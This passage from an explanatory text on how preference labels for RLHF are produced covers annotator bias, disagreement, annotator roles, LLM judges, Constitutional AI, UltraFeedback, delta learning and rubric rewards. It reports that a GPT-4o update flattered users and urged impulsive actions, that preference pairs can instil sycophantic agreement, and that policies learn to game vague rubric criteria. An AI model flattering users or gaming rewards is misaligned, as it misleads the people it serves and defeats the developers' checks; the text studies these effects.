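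In a second experiment, the researchers instructed models to write either cautiously or assertively, without showing crowdworkers those instructions. They then checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive responses. Crowdworkers also reported more errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer, partly because the cautious responses were often shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

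Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that this doesn't show which causes the other, since a good response may also sound more confident. They got better evidence by instructing the models to change their tone, but their own error checks weren't strictly unbiased, and the models are long out of date. The study shows that tone can mislead annotators, though the size of the effect may differ now that errors are rarer and harder to spot.

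Hosking and colleagues also suspected that preference training makes models more assertive than their quality justifies. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a model from Cohere at the same perceived quality. The two models differed in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. A proper test would start from one model and vary only the preference training.

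### Agreement with the user

An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, showed how users' reactions can reward agreement. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

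In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a later account, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and that this and other changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. OpenAI still considered the ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong.

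A thumbs-up, like a choice between two responses, doesn't show what the person is rewarding. Someone who has just described an argument with their sister may give a thumbs-up to a response that takes their side, and the rating records only that first reaction, even if they regret following the advice a week later.

OpenAI's checks before release had a similar weakness. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but the company released it because the results of A/B tests were favourable. These tests give different users different versions of a product and compare their reactions. If users like flattery at first, a flattering model can do well both in training on their ratings and in a test of how much they like it.

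This is OpenAI's own diagnosis, and the update also adjusted the model's default personality, so the new reward may not have been the only cause. The episode is weaker evidence about paid annotators who judge responses to other people's prompts.

### Error and real disagreement

When two annotators give different labels, one may have made a mistake, or both may have reported their preferences correctly. Agreement figures alone can't tell these cases apart. Suppose all annotators prefer the same response in each pair but press the wrong button 15% of the time. Two of them will agree with probability

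0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745.

Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but on every pair 85% of people prefer one response and 15% prefer the other. Two people chosen at random will again agree 74.5% of the time, close to what OpenAI found among its annotators. Asking the same people again would distinguish the two explanations, because careless annotators would match their own earlier answers only 74.5% of the time, while people with stable preferences would always match them.

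Zhang and colleagues read pairs on which annotators disagreed in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets with several labels per pair. They recovered the individual labels that the published versions had merged, and set aside pairs where everyone had recorded a tie or only a slight preference. Annotators still disagreed about the winner in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's.

The researchers built a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 disputed pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then classified another 50 pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages for all categories, including those not listed below, add up to more than 100.

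| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discussed several factors in 356 words, while the other said in 53 words that it depended on the person. An annotator could prefer either one without making a mistake. Another prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response the model described itself as a robust server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited. Both responses were based on reasonable readings of the request.

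The remaining categories include disputes about whether a model should refuse and about which of two refusals of the same request is better. Disputes over two refusals made up 20% of the MultiPref disputes but none of those from HelpSteer2. The causes of disagreement therefore depend heavily on which prompts a dataset contains.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than 75% of the disagreements involved individual preferences or unclear prompts. This is good evidence against treating every minority label as a mistake. But the researchers inferred the causes from the responses, without asking the annotators to explain their choices, and agreed only moderately with one another about them. No annotator labelled the same pair twice, so we can't tell whether someone who chose the shorter necklace answer had a lasting taste for short answers or was in a hurry that day. Ghafouri and colleagues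 would call a lasting taste a genuine preference, and might call a hurried choice an artifact.

Factual errors in the responses also make it harder to separate annotators' mistakes from their preferences. One annotator may miss a false statement that another notices, or both may notice it and disagree about how much it matters in an otherwise excellent answer. More careful checking would resolve only the first kind of disagreement.

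Ordinary reward models make little distinction between disputed and undisputed pairs of responses. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict annotators' combined ratings on HelpSteer2's five-point scale. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 when different annotators strongly preferred different responses, and 0.86 when most annotators called the pair a tie. A policy trained on such scores would be rewarded almost as strongly for taking one side of a dispute as for giving an answer everyone liked.

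They also trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each response, an approach related to one Siththaranjan and colleagues tested. These models identified disputed pairs better, scoring 0.16 higher on the same scale, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A developer could use such a model to find disputes, but would still have to decide whose preference the policy should follow.

### Three roles for annotators

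*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators, based on why a developer consults them. Under *extension*, annotators apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. Under *evidence*, they help the designers find out either a fact or what a community thinks. Under *authority*, they have some right to decide how the model behaves because they represent the population. The designers then have reason to follow even a decision they think is wrong.

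Coyne's example of a contested case is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Suppose that 62 of 100 annotators prefer Response A, which says that Joe Biden won, and 38 prefer Response B, which politely declines to discuss elections. The table shows how Coyne's criteria apply to this invented result, with the two kinds of evidence in separate rows.

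| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check the labels | What to do with 62 to 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which response fits company policy? | Compare them with the designers' answers | Follow the designers, who may overrule the majority |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Is the response true, given what you know? | Look for agreement between annotators | Settle who won, usually with a single verdict |
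| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views | Which response would the community prefer? | Don't require agreement with designers or other annotators | Record the share, 0.62, as a soft label |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the model be able to answer this? | Don't require agreement with designers or other annotators | Perhaps take a majority vote and choose A |

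The same 100 answers can therefore produce opposite labels. If company policy is to avoid election questions, B is the chosen response under the extension role, and the 62 people who preferred A misunderstood the policy. Treating the answers as a survey of public opinion gives a soft label of 0.62, which corresponds to a score difference of about 0.49 in favour of A. Treating them as a majority vote makes A the chosen response.

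Evidence can establish that Biden won, but not whether a model should discuss elections. Coyne recommends the authority role here because a refusal raises questions of democratic legitimacy. This is uncomfortable, because if 62 people had preferred B, the public's vote would have given the developer a reason to withhold a true answer. Coyne allows that annotators' discretion may have limits, but in practice the developer would probably have to set them.

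It is also unclear which population should decide. A random sample of Americans could plausibly claim the right to decide how a model discusses an American election, but people elsewhere use the same model. The developer also has to agree to be bound by the result. Coyne compares this with a government setting up an independent agency, but a company gives up little control if it can cancel the annotation contract after a vote it dislikes.

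Coyne finds all three roles in published work. InstructGPT mostly fits extension, since OpenAI screened candidate labelers for agreement with its researchers and acknowledged that it was aligning the model to the researchers' preferences. Anthropic's helpful and harmless project fits evidence better, because workers interpreted the criteria themselves. Coyne's example of authority is jury learning, a 2022 method in which a jury of annotators decides, though the developer still specifies which groups are on the jury and in what proportions.

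Mixing roles can defeat the purpose of collecting labels. A developer that wants to learn what the public finds offensive shouldn't remove annotators for disagreeing with its staff. OpenAI's instruction to judge whether responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" didn't make clear whose understanding of those words should count. Coyne suggests that such instructions may partly explain low agreement, because some annotators guess what the company wants while others give their own opinion. Coyne's paper includes no experiment, but this would be easy to test by giving different groups the same pairs with differently worded instructions.

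Companies could also use annotators to avoid responsibility. A developer could say that representative annotators had decided how its model behaves, even though it selected them for agreeing with it and overruled them when they didn't. The public would then blame the annotators for the developer's decisions.

How a developer should treat the inconsistent annotators that Ghafouri and colleagues identified also depends on the role of the labels. If the labels extend the developer's own judgements, it can remove anyone who doesn't reproduce those judgements reliably. If they are evidence about a fact, it is sensible to give unreliable annotators less weight. But if the labels carry authority, inconsistency doesn't disqualify an annotator, just as elections count the votes of people who decide in the polling booth. Removing half the sample because its members judge harm less uniformly would then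 take away the votes of a group that also happens to be more permissive.

Coyne recommends using separate annotation pipelines for different qualities. Designers could use annotators to extend their own judgement on tone, because they have a legitimate interest in how their product sounds. People with medical knowledge could check a drug dose, a representative sample could judge whether repeating offensive song lyrics is acceptable, and a group with authority could decide about political controversies. The results would still have to be combined into one training signal, and Coyne acknowledges that choosing how much weight to give each one raises the same question of who should decide.

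## How preference labels are made without human annotators

A strong language model can compare two responses for less than a cent, while a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, according to Lambert's estimates for 2026. Developers use model comparisons in several ways, and some construct pairs so that neither a person nor a model has to compare the responses. Nearly all of these methods still depend on people, though often indirectly.

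### Labelling a pair with an LLM judge

The simplest method replaces the human annotator with a language model and leaves the rest of training unchanged. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2 models to judge summaries and chat responses.

The prompt starts with instructions. A short version asks which summary is better, and a longer one defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much as guidelines for annotators do. A few solved examples can follow. The original text and the two responses, numbered 1 and 2, come next. The prompt ends with "Preferred Summary=", so the natural next token is the number of the better response. For harmlessness, the prompt asks for the *more* harmful response, so the answer has to be reversed, like the labels from Anthropic's workers who were trying to provoke harmful behaviour.

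The judge doesn't have to write its answer, because the researchers read off the probabilities it gives to "1" and "2" as the next token. Suppose Response A comes first, and the judge gives 0.60 to "1", 0.15 to "2" and the remaining 0.25 to other tokens. Dividing by the sum of the first two makes them add up to one, so A gets

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80.

The researchers then swap the responses and run the judge again. A is now number 2. If the judge gives 0.40 to each number, A gets 0.50 this time. The label is the average of the two runs:

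(0.80 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.65.

This soft label goes straight into the loss described earlier.

The researchers can also first ask the judge to explain which response is better, add the explanation to the prompt, and then read the probabilities of "1" and "2". These explanations can contain mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, the judge marked down a summary for claiming that the writer's girlfriend had finished college, when the summary had mentioned her "lack of college graduation".

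To choose among these prompts, Lee and colleagues checked the judge against existing human labels. The best prompt was different for each task:

| Task | Agreement with the plain prompt | Best agreement | What the best prompt added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 76.1% | 78.0% | Detailed instructions and reasoning |
| Helpfulness | 67.8% | 69.1% | Reasoning |
| Harmlessness | 69.4% | 72.1% | Two solved examples |

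Agreement with human labels on summaries fell to 69.8% when the prompt included detailed instructions and eight solved examples. A developer who has no human labels for a new task can't measure this agreement and would have to guess which prompt to use.

Some research groups have trained models to act as judges. Lambert finds few of these models in documented training recipes, and thinks most developers don't need one because the leading general models are already trained extensively for judging. He also notes that a judge now usually explains its reasoning before writing its choice, whereas earlier methods directly read the probabilities of "A" and "B".

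### Position bias and repeated votes

Each pair is run twice, once in each order, because of position bias, a tendency to prefer a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Lee and colleagues measured how often the judge picked the same position in both orders, and therefore chose a different response each time.

| Judge | Same position picked in both orders | Position it favoured in those cases |
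|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L (large) | 18% | First, 94% of the time |
| PaLM 2 S (small) | 21% | Second, 91% of the time |
| PaLM 2 XS (extra small) | 56% | Second, 99% of the time |

Even the direction of the bias varies between models in the same family, so a developer can't correct for it with a fixed rule such as adding a little to the second response's score. These models are now old, and a current judge may be much less biased, but checking takes only one extra run per pair.

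When a judge strongly favors one position, averaging its scores over both orders moves the label toward a tie. Suppose the small judge gives A a score of 0.1 when A comes first and 0.9 when it comes second. The average is 0.5, which counts as a tie in training the reward model. This is correct, because the judge has shown no preference between the two responses, but the developer has run the judge twice and learned almost nothing about the pair. If the developer had used one order and kept only the winner, the label would have recorded a clear preference for whichever response came second.

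The average corrects for position only approximately. In the example with 0.8 and 0.5, if position shifts the judge's log-odds by a fixed amount, up in one order and down in the other, the judge's preference without the shift would be 0.67. The average is 0.65, and a difference this small hardly matters for training.

Developers can also run the judge many times at a temperature above zero and count the votes. If 13 of 20 runs choose A, the label is again 0.65, with a sampling error of about 0.1. Voting works even when the developer can't see token probabilities, and it suits judges that write out their reasoning, because the reasoning can differ between runs. It doesn't reduce position bias unless the runs are split between the two orders of the responses, because a judge that favours the second response will favour it in every run.

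Averaging over repeated runs has had mixed effects on label quality. Lee and colleagues averaged over 16 explanations for each order of the two summaries, and agreement with human labels fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, with the largest drop at the highest temperature. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues averaged over five samples of reasoning and got a small improvement on 438 test comparisons.

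Lee and colleagues compared averages over several explanations, sampled at higher temperatures, with a single explanation at temperature zero, so both the number of explanations and the temperature changed. The higher temperature may have produced worse explanations, as they suspect, and averaging may have recovered part of the loss. Testing a single explanation at each of the higher temperatures would have separated the two effects. Increasing the number of samples from 4 to 16 changed agreement by at most 0.4 points, so most of any effect from averaging was already present with 4 samples.

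### Constitutional AI, the origin of the method

Large-scale labelling by a model began with *Constitutional AI* in 2022. Before the labelling stage, a model criticised its own responses to harmful requests, rewrote them in line with one of the researchers' 16 principles, and was trained on the rewritten versions. The resulting model wrote both responses in each pair to be compared for harmlessness.

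The judge was usually a pretrained model without fine-tuning. Its prompt gave several solved examples, then presented the pair of responses as a multiple-choice question. The researchers picked a principle at random for each pair, and informally judged that this made the reward model more robust than using the same principle every time.

Soft labels, taken from the judge's probabilities, worked much better than hard labels of 0 or 1. But when the judge reasoned first, it usually ended by naming the better option and then gave that option a probability close to 1, which made the probabilities nearly useless as soft labels. A label of 0.99 trains the reward model toward a score difference of about 4.6, even if the pair was nearly a tie. Bai and colleagues therefore limited these labels to between 0.40 and 0.60, which caps the target difference at about 0.41. Without the limit, the trained policy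 gave more extreme responses. The limit is crude, because an obvious case and a fairly close one can both end up at 0.60.

The criterion for preferring one response over another is easy to change with this method. Some overtrained versions of the policy scolded users or ended their answers with reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage choosing responses that overreacted, which seemed to help. With human labels, the same change would have required new instructions for annotators and another round of data collection.

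Bai and colleagues trained a single reward model on both the AI labels and the human labels for helpfulness. Human preferences also influenced some of the AI labels, because the judge in the version with reasoning had already been trained with RLHF on helpfulness data. They used this model because it gave better explanations than a pretrained model.

Anthropic still uses models to make preference data, according to its recent statements, but these give little detail. In January 2026, it replaced its list of separate principles with a new constitution, a long document that explains why it wants Claude to have certain values. Claude uses the constitution to make several kinds of training data, including "rankings of possible responses". The following month, the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 listed both RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback among the model's training methods.

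The June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 names neither method in its short account of training, but it mentions synthetic data from other models and crowd workers who help with "preference selection". Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, archived in August, includes preference data for reinforcement learning in its description of the training text. Both people and models therefore seem to supply preferences, though outsiders don't know the proportions.

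### UltraFeedback and ratings turned into pairs

A judge can rate responses instead of choosing between them. *UltraFeedback* (2023) is the best-known dataset made this way, and Lambert credits it with starting the wave of work on DPO. Each prompt has four responses. GPT-4 read all four together and rated each for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It also wrote a critique of every response, 255,864 in all.

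Rating the four responses together was meant to keep the scores consistent, since a judge given one response at a time may be stricter on some runs than on others. It also makes the scores partly relative, because a mediocre response may score higher next to three poor ones. The effect of position is also harder to correct for, since putting each response in each position once takes four runs.

These invented ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, show how scores become preference labels:

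| | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3.75 |
| Response 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.00 |
| Response 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.75 |
| Response 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.50 |

Responses 1 and 3 have the same average, so that pair gets no label. The other five pairs each get one, and a developer can use all five or keep only one pair per prompt.

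The ranking depends on both the ratings and the weights given to them. With equal weights, Response 2 ranks first. If a developer counted only helpfulness, the same GPT-4 ratings would put Response 1 first and Response 2 third. Whoever writes the averaging formula in effect decides how much an untrue statement counts against an otherwise useful answer.

*UltraFeedback* reports 340,025 pairs of responses. It collected 255,864 responses, four for each prompt, which could form about 384,000 pairs. Ties like the one above may account for the missing 11%.

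### Labels from a reward model, and from the policy itself

A developer who already has a reward model can use it to label new pairs. The reward model scores both responses, and the one with the higher score is labeled as preferred. The developer can also use the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the score difference into a soft label.

Training a second reward model of the same kind on the first one's labels would mostly reproduce the first. The labels are more useful for DPO, which needs pairs but can't use a score directly. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, the reward model picks the chosen and rejected ones, and the developer repeats this as the policy changes. If people labelled the reward model's training data, the new pairs indirectly reflect their preferences, but the new labels are still synthetic. They also become less reliable as the policy changes, which Lee and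 colleagues describe as the reward model going stale.

The policy can also judge its own responses. Yuan and colleagues (2024) proposed self-rewarding training, in which one model writes responses and then scores them using a second prompt. They used a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. In *Just Say What You Want*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried the method on Mistral-7B, which is a tenth the size, with about 60,000 prompts. The model rated more than 80% of its responses 4 out of 5.

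Scores that bunch together like this give few usable labels. If each response independently has an 80% chance of getting a 4, a pair has at least a 64% chance of a tie. Part of the problem may be how the researchers read the scores. Two responses can both get a 4 even if the model's probability was split between 4 and 5 for one and between 3 and 4 for the other. The token probabilities would show the difference, but it is unclear whether such small differences track quality in a model of this size.

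A model that judges its own text may also favour it over text from other models. This bias matters less when the policy generated both responses.

### Labels fixed by construction

For the remaining kinds of pair, the developer either knows which response will be labelled as chosen before anyone reads them, or chooses it with a mechanical test that needs no judgement.

Mathematics offers the simplest test. A program compares each response's final answer with a stored answer key, and pairs a correct response with an incorrect one. It can be wrong about the reasoning, since a response that reaches the right number through two errors still wins. It also depends on the policy getting some answers right and others wrong. If the policy solves a problem with probability *p*, then *n* attempts include at least one of each with probability

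1 − *p<sup>n</sup>* − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

A preference pair can be made without annotators by matching a correct attempt at a problem with an incorrect one. If the policy solves a problem with probability *p* = 0.5, two attempts give such a pair half the time. At *p* = 0.95, two attempts give one only 9.5% of the time, and eight attempts about 34% of the time. These pairs are therefore scarce on problems that the policy has nearly mastered, which are also the problems where they are least needed.

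When every attempt is wrong, a developer can still pair a nearly correct answer with a worse one. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) describes earlier work by Yao and colleagues, who improved models with such "wrong-over-wrong" pairs on tasks that included writing biographies. They tried several ways of deciding which answer was less wrong, and asking GPT-4 worked best, so this method again needs a judge to make the labels.

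A second method is to change the prompt. Suppose the full prompt is "Explain how tides work in under 50 words, for a child". The developer gives one copy of the model the full prompt and another only "Explain how tides work". Both responses go into the dataset under the full prompt, with the first labeled as chosen. The label is wrong if the first response doesn't meet the constraints, or if the second happens to be short and simple anyway. A program can count the words, but it is harder to check whether an explanation suits a child. Bilibili produced its model-written refusals in a similar way, by giving a model an added instruction to refuse and using its output as the chosen response.

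Xu and colleagues used this idea to avoid the bunched scores. They asked the policy for "a top-notch response that merits a perfect score of 10 out of 10" and labelled the result as chosen. They also asked for a lower-scoring response and labelled it as rejected. They raised the lower score from 3 in the first round of training to 5 in the second and 9 in the third, so that the pairs became harder to tell apart as the policy improved.

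The paper includes a proof that the first response will be better on average, but the proof assumes that the scores, as the model interprets them, track the response's true quality. A sceptic would doubt this assumption, especially for a model asked to write a 9 in one run and a 10 in the next. The method also relied on outside judgement from the start, since the researchers trained one of their two models on GPT-4's ratings in *UltraFeedback* before the first round.

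### Delta learning and Olmo 3

The third construction takes the chosen response from a stronger model and the rejected one from a weaker model for every prompt. Some of the labels will be wrong, because the weaker model sometimes gives the better answer. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* proposes that a policy can learn from the difference in quality between the two responses, the delta, even when the stronger model isn't very strong and the chosen response is poor.

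The formulas for the reward model and the best policy suggest how this is possible. Putting Pukdee and colleagues' score for pairs from two separate sources, ln(*p*<sub>+</sub>/*p*<sub>−</sub>), into the formula for the best policy gives

π\*(*y* | *x*) ∝ π<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*) · ( *p*<sub>+</sub>(*y* | *x*) / *p*<sub>−</sub>(*y* | *x*) )<sup>1/β</sup>.

Suppose the stronger source answers a question correctly 60% of the time, the weaker one 40% of the time, and the policy already does so 70% of the time. Assume for simplicity that correctness is the only difference between the sources. Correct answers then have a ratio of 1.5, and incorrect ones a ratio of 0.67. At β = 1, the policy's new share of correct answers is

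(0.70 × 1.5) / (0.70 × 1.5 + 0.30 × 0.67) ≈ 0.84.

The policy ends up performing much better than the source of its chosen responses. Supervised fine-tuning on those responses would have lowered its performance towards 60%.

The weakness is the simplifying assumption. If the stronger source also uses headings 60% of the time and the weaker one 40%, the policy learns by the same arithmetic to use more headings, whether or not they help. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a more troubling case, in which the policy acquires a tendency to agree with the user from pairs whose content is neutral. Some of its tests paired Qwen3-32B's responses, labeled as chosen, with those of Qwen3-0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller, labeled as rejected.

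The research institute Ai2 used delta learning to train Olmo 3, an open model. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers first trained the model's reasoning version to imitate example responses. Further training on reasoning text from Qwen3 32B made it worse, which they took as a sign that it had almost nothing left to learn by imitation. They instead used the Qwen3 responses as the chosen responses in preference pairs, and made the rejected ones as poor as they could to widen the quality gap between the two. DPO on the resulting dataset, Dolci Think DPO, improved the model on a wide range of benchmarks.

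This is good evidence that text which is useless for imitation can still be useful in a comparison, but it doesn't show that every pairing of a strong and a weak model will work. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) trained small models on pairs from one fixed combination of models at a time, and compared the results with those from a mixed preference dataset built for another small model, OLMo2-1B. The table shows the change in Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct's average score on seven benchmarks from its starting value of 40.19%.

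| Training pairs | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Mixed preference dataset | +3.18 |
| OLMo 2, 32B over 1B | +1.32 |
| OLMo 2, 7B over 1B | +0.78 |
| Gemma 2, 27B over 9B | +0.33 |
| Qwen3, 32B over 0.6B | +0.17 |
| Qwen3, 4B over 0.6B | +0.15 |

The five fixed combinations raised the average by 0.55 points, about a sixth of the gain from the mixed dataset. Most of the 0.55 points came from one benchmark, IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. On the other six benchmarks, the average change ranged from a loss of half a point to a gain of one point.

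A larger difference in size didn't reliably help either. Replacing Qwen3's 4B model with the 32B model as the source of chosen responses made almost no difference here, and when the student was Gemma2-2B-it, the gain fell from 1.64 points to 0.32. Perhaps the 4B and 32B models differ from the 0.6B model mainly in style or in ways that a small student can't use.

These results don't contradict Olmo 3's, because the students were small chat models and the Olmo team was training a model to reason at length. They suggest that a developer should test whether a combination of models produces useful labels for the policy being trained before labelling a whole dataset with it.

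### Rewards without a stored pair

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each response. Stored preference pairs are one way to get it, because they can be used to train a reward model that scores responses. If a judge model can score responses during training, the developer needs neither the pairs nor the reward model.

Lee and colleagues call their version direct RLAIF. The judge reads one response and a prompt that asks for a score from 1 to 10. The researchers take the probability of each possible score and compute the average:

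*s* = Σ *i* · *P*(*i*), for *i* from 1 to 10.

If the judge assigns a probability of 0.2 to a score of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, then the weighted average *s* is 7.1. Rescaling *s* to the range from −1 to 1 gives about 0.36, which is the value used to train the policy.

Since the judge sees one response at a time, the order of responses can't bias it. There is also no reward model to become outdated as the policy changes. However, the judge has to run on every response the policy writes in training, which can take far more runs than labelling a dataset once. To save computation, Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2 XS, which had contradicted itself on more than half the pairs, as the judge. In the helpfulness experiment, the judge and the untrained policy were the same model.

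Rubrics make the score less dependent on a single overall impression. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, each with a weight or priority. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks a museum curator to suggest five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. One hard rule requires exactly five artefacts, another requires each to come from a different culture and period, and softer principles cover clarity and style. Reinforcement learning with such rubrics spread in late 2024 and 2025, as developers looked for something close to an answer key for questions that don't have one.

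A rubric for the sourdough question might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the starter is probably alive | 5 | Yes | No |
| Explains how to feed it | 3 | Yes | No |
| Says how long recovery takes | 1 | Yes | No |
| Suggests starting again without trying to feed it | −2 | No | Yes |
| **Total** | | **9** | **−2** |

For each answer, a judge decides which criteria apply, and a program adds up their weights to produce a score. During training, the policy writes several answers to a prompt and learns to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. This method compares answers by their scores and does not record preferences between them.

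Models usually write the rubrics as well. One prompt that Lambert reproduces gives the model a science question and a reference answer and asks for 7 to 20 criteria, weighted from 1 to 5 for good features and −1 or −2 for common mistakes. Writing a separate rubric for every prompt is expensive, so developers often start from a general rubric for each subject.

Both methods depend heavily on the judge's prompt. If a vague sentence about flour is enough to satisfy "explains how to feed it", the policy will learn to keep writing that sentence. A developer can read a sample of stored pairs before training begins, but here has to inspect the scores during or after training.

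### Where human input remains

People still write or approve the criterion in most of these methods, and several methods rely on human preference labels collected earlier for another purpose. The last column omits prompts, which may come from people in any of the methods.

| Method | What decides the label or reward | Where human input remains |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | A model's choice, averaged over both orders | Instructions, and existing human labels used to choose the judge's prompt |
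| Constitutional AI (2022) | A model's choice under a written principle | The principles, solved examples, and all helpfulness labels |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4's ratings on four criteria | The criteria and the formula that combines the ratings |
| Existing reward model | The higher of two scores | The human labels, if any, in the reward model's training data |
| Policy judging itself | The policy's own scores | The scoring prompt and the data that first trained the policy |
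| Correct against incorrect answer | A program and an answer key | The answer key, where people wrote it |
| With and without a constraint | The prompt that produced each response | The choice of constraints |
| Stronger against weaker model | Which model wrote the response | The choice of models, and the tests that rank them |
| Direct judge reward | A model's score for one response | The scoring prompt |
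| Rubric reward | A model's verdict on each criterion | Reference answers where people wrote them, and instructions for writing rubrics |

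## What synthetic labels represent

When a model chooses between two responses, the record looks the same as if a person had chosen. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, separate the two cases with a pair of probabilities. For a prompt *x* and responses A and B, *g*<sub>H</sub>(A, B | *x*) is the probability that a person prefers A, and *g*<sub>J</sub>(A, B | *x*) is the probability that the LLM judge does. A human label is a random draw from the first and a synthetic label a draw from the second. The judge is biased, in their sense, on any pair for which

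*g*<sub>J</sub>(A, B | *x*) ≠ *g*<sub>H</sub>(A, B | *x*).

This notation leaves out the judge's instruction, *c*. The same judge can prefer A when instructed to choose the more helpful response and B when instructed to choose the less harmful one, so a fuller version is *g*<sub>J</sub>(A, B | *x*, *c*). The notation for the human probability is also incomplete, because that probability depends on which people a developer asks and what the developer asks them.

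If the principle in the judge's instruction varies from pair to pair, as it did in *Constitutional AI*, the labels reflect an average over principles. Suppose a judge would give response A a probability of 0.9 under one principle and 0.3 under another, and each principle is equally likely. The labels then favour A 60% of the time, although neither principle produces that probability.

### A reward model as a copy of the judge

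A reward model trained on enough of these labels learns the judge's probabilities. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the best difference between its two scores is

*r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln( *g*<sub>J</sub> / (1 − *g*<sub>J</sub>) ).

The human probability doesn't appear in this formula, so people's preferences affect the reward model only as far as the judge already shares them.

Distillation usually means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to a chapter summary from the publisher Manning, it is the most common use of synthetic data and has largely replaced human-written answers in instruction tuning. By extension, training a reward model on a judge's labels distills the judge's preferences into the reward model, just as training it on human labels compresses the preferences of a group of annotators.

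The reward model is an imperfect copy of the judge. The judge can compare two responses side by side and reason about them, but the reward model scores each response separately and never receives the judge's instruction. It also can't reproduce any cycles in the judge's preferences. Labelling more pairs with the same judge makes the reward model match the judge more closely, but doesn't change how much the judge's preferences differ from people's.

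### The human influence that remains

Lambert describes RLHF as rooted in the idea of keeping a human influence on models. When the method first worked, people were the only source of feedback that was reliable and specific enough. That stopped being true as models improved, and much of the human influence became indirect.

Some of the human judgment in synthetic labels comes from the judge's own training. People wrote most of the text that a typical judge learned from, and many judges were also trained on human preference labels. An annotator's choice between two cake recipes years ago may slightly affect how a judge compares two answers about sourdough today. Nobody can trace that effect, and the annotator had no chance to disagree with the new label.

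The developer's instruction and choice of judge influence synthetic labels more directly. Choosing a judge is like choosing which annotators to hire. Developers often choose one by comparing candidates' labels with a set of human labels, so a few thousand human labels can help determine which judge produces millions of synthetic ones. But this comparison only tests the judges on the kinds of pairs in that set.

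### Noise and bias

A common rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while synthetic labels are biased but have little noise. Manning describes human labels as "high-noise and low-bias". Noise is the variation that averages out over many labels, and bias is the difference that remains.

Suppose 65% of people prefer the shorter of two answers about sourdough, while a judge picks it 10% of the time. The table shows what a developer would expect after collecting more labels on this pair, with one standard error in brackets.

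| Labels from each source | People choosing the shorter answer | Judge choosing the shorter answer | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 65% (9.5 points) | 10% (6.0 points) | 55 points |
| 100 | 65% (4.8 points) | 10% (3.0 points) | 55 points |
| 10,000 | 65% (0.5 points) | 10% (0.3 points) | 55 points |

More labels make both estimates more precise but don't make them converge. A reward model fitted to the human labels would score the shorter answer about 0.62 higher, while one fitted to the judge's labels would score the longer answer about 2.20 higher.

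A smaller bias can be worth accepting. The expected squared error of an estimate is its bias squared plus its variance. For *n* human labels on this pair, that is 0.65 × 0.35 / *n*, or about 0.23/*n*. If a judge's token probabilities gave the shorter answer 0.55 instead of 0.10, the judge would be 0.10 below the human rate of 0.65, for a squared error of 0.01. It would take 23 human labels to do better. Most pairs in preference datasets have only one human label, so a slightly biased judge can be more accurate on a single pair.

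This advantage shrinks when a reward model learns from many similar pairs. People's errors on different pairs partly cancel, but a judge that favours longer answers will favour them on every pair. This follows from how errors average, and its practical importance depends on how large the bias is and how often it points the same way.

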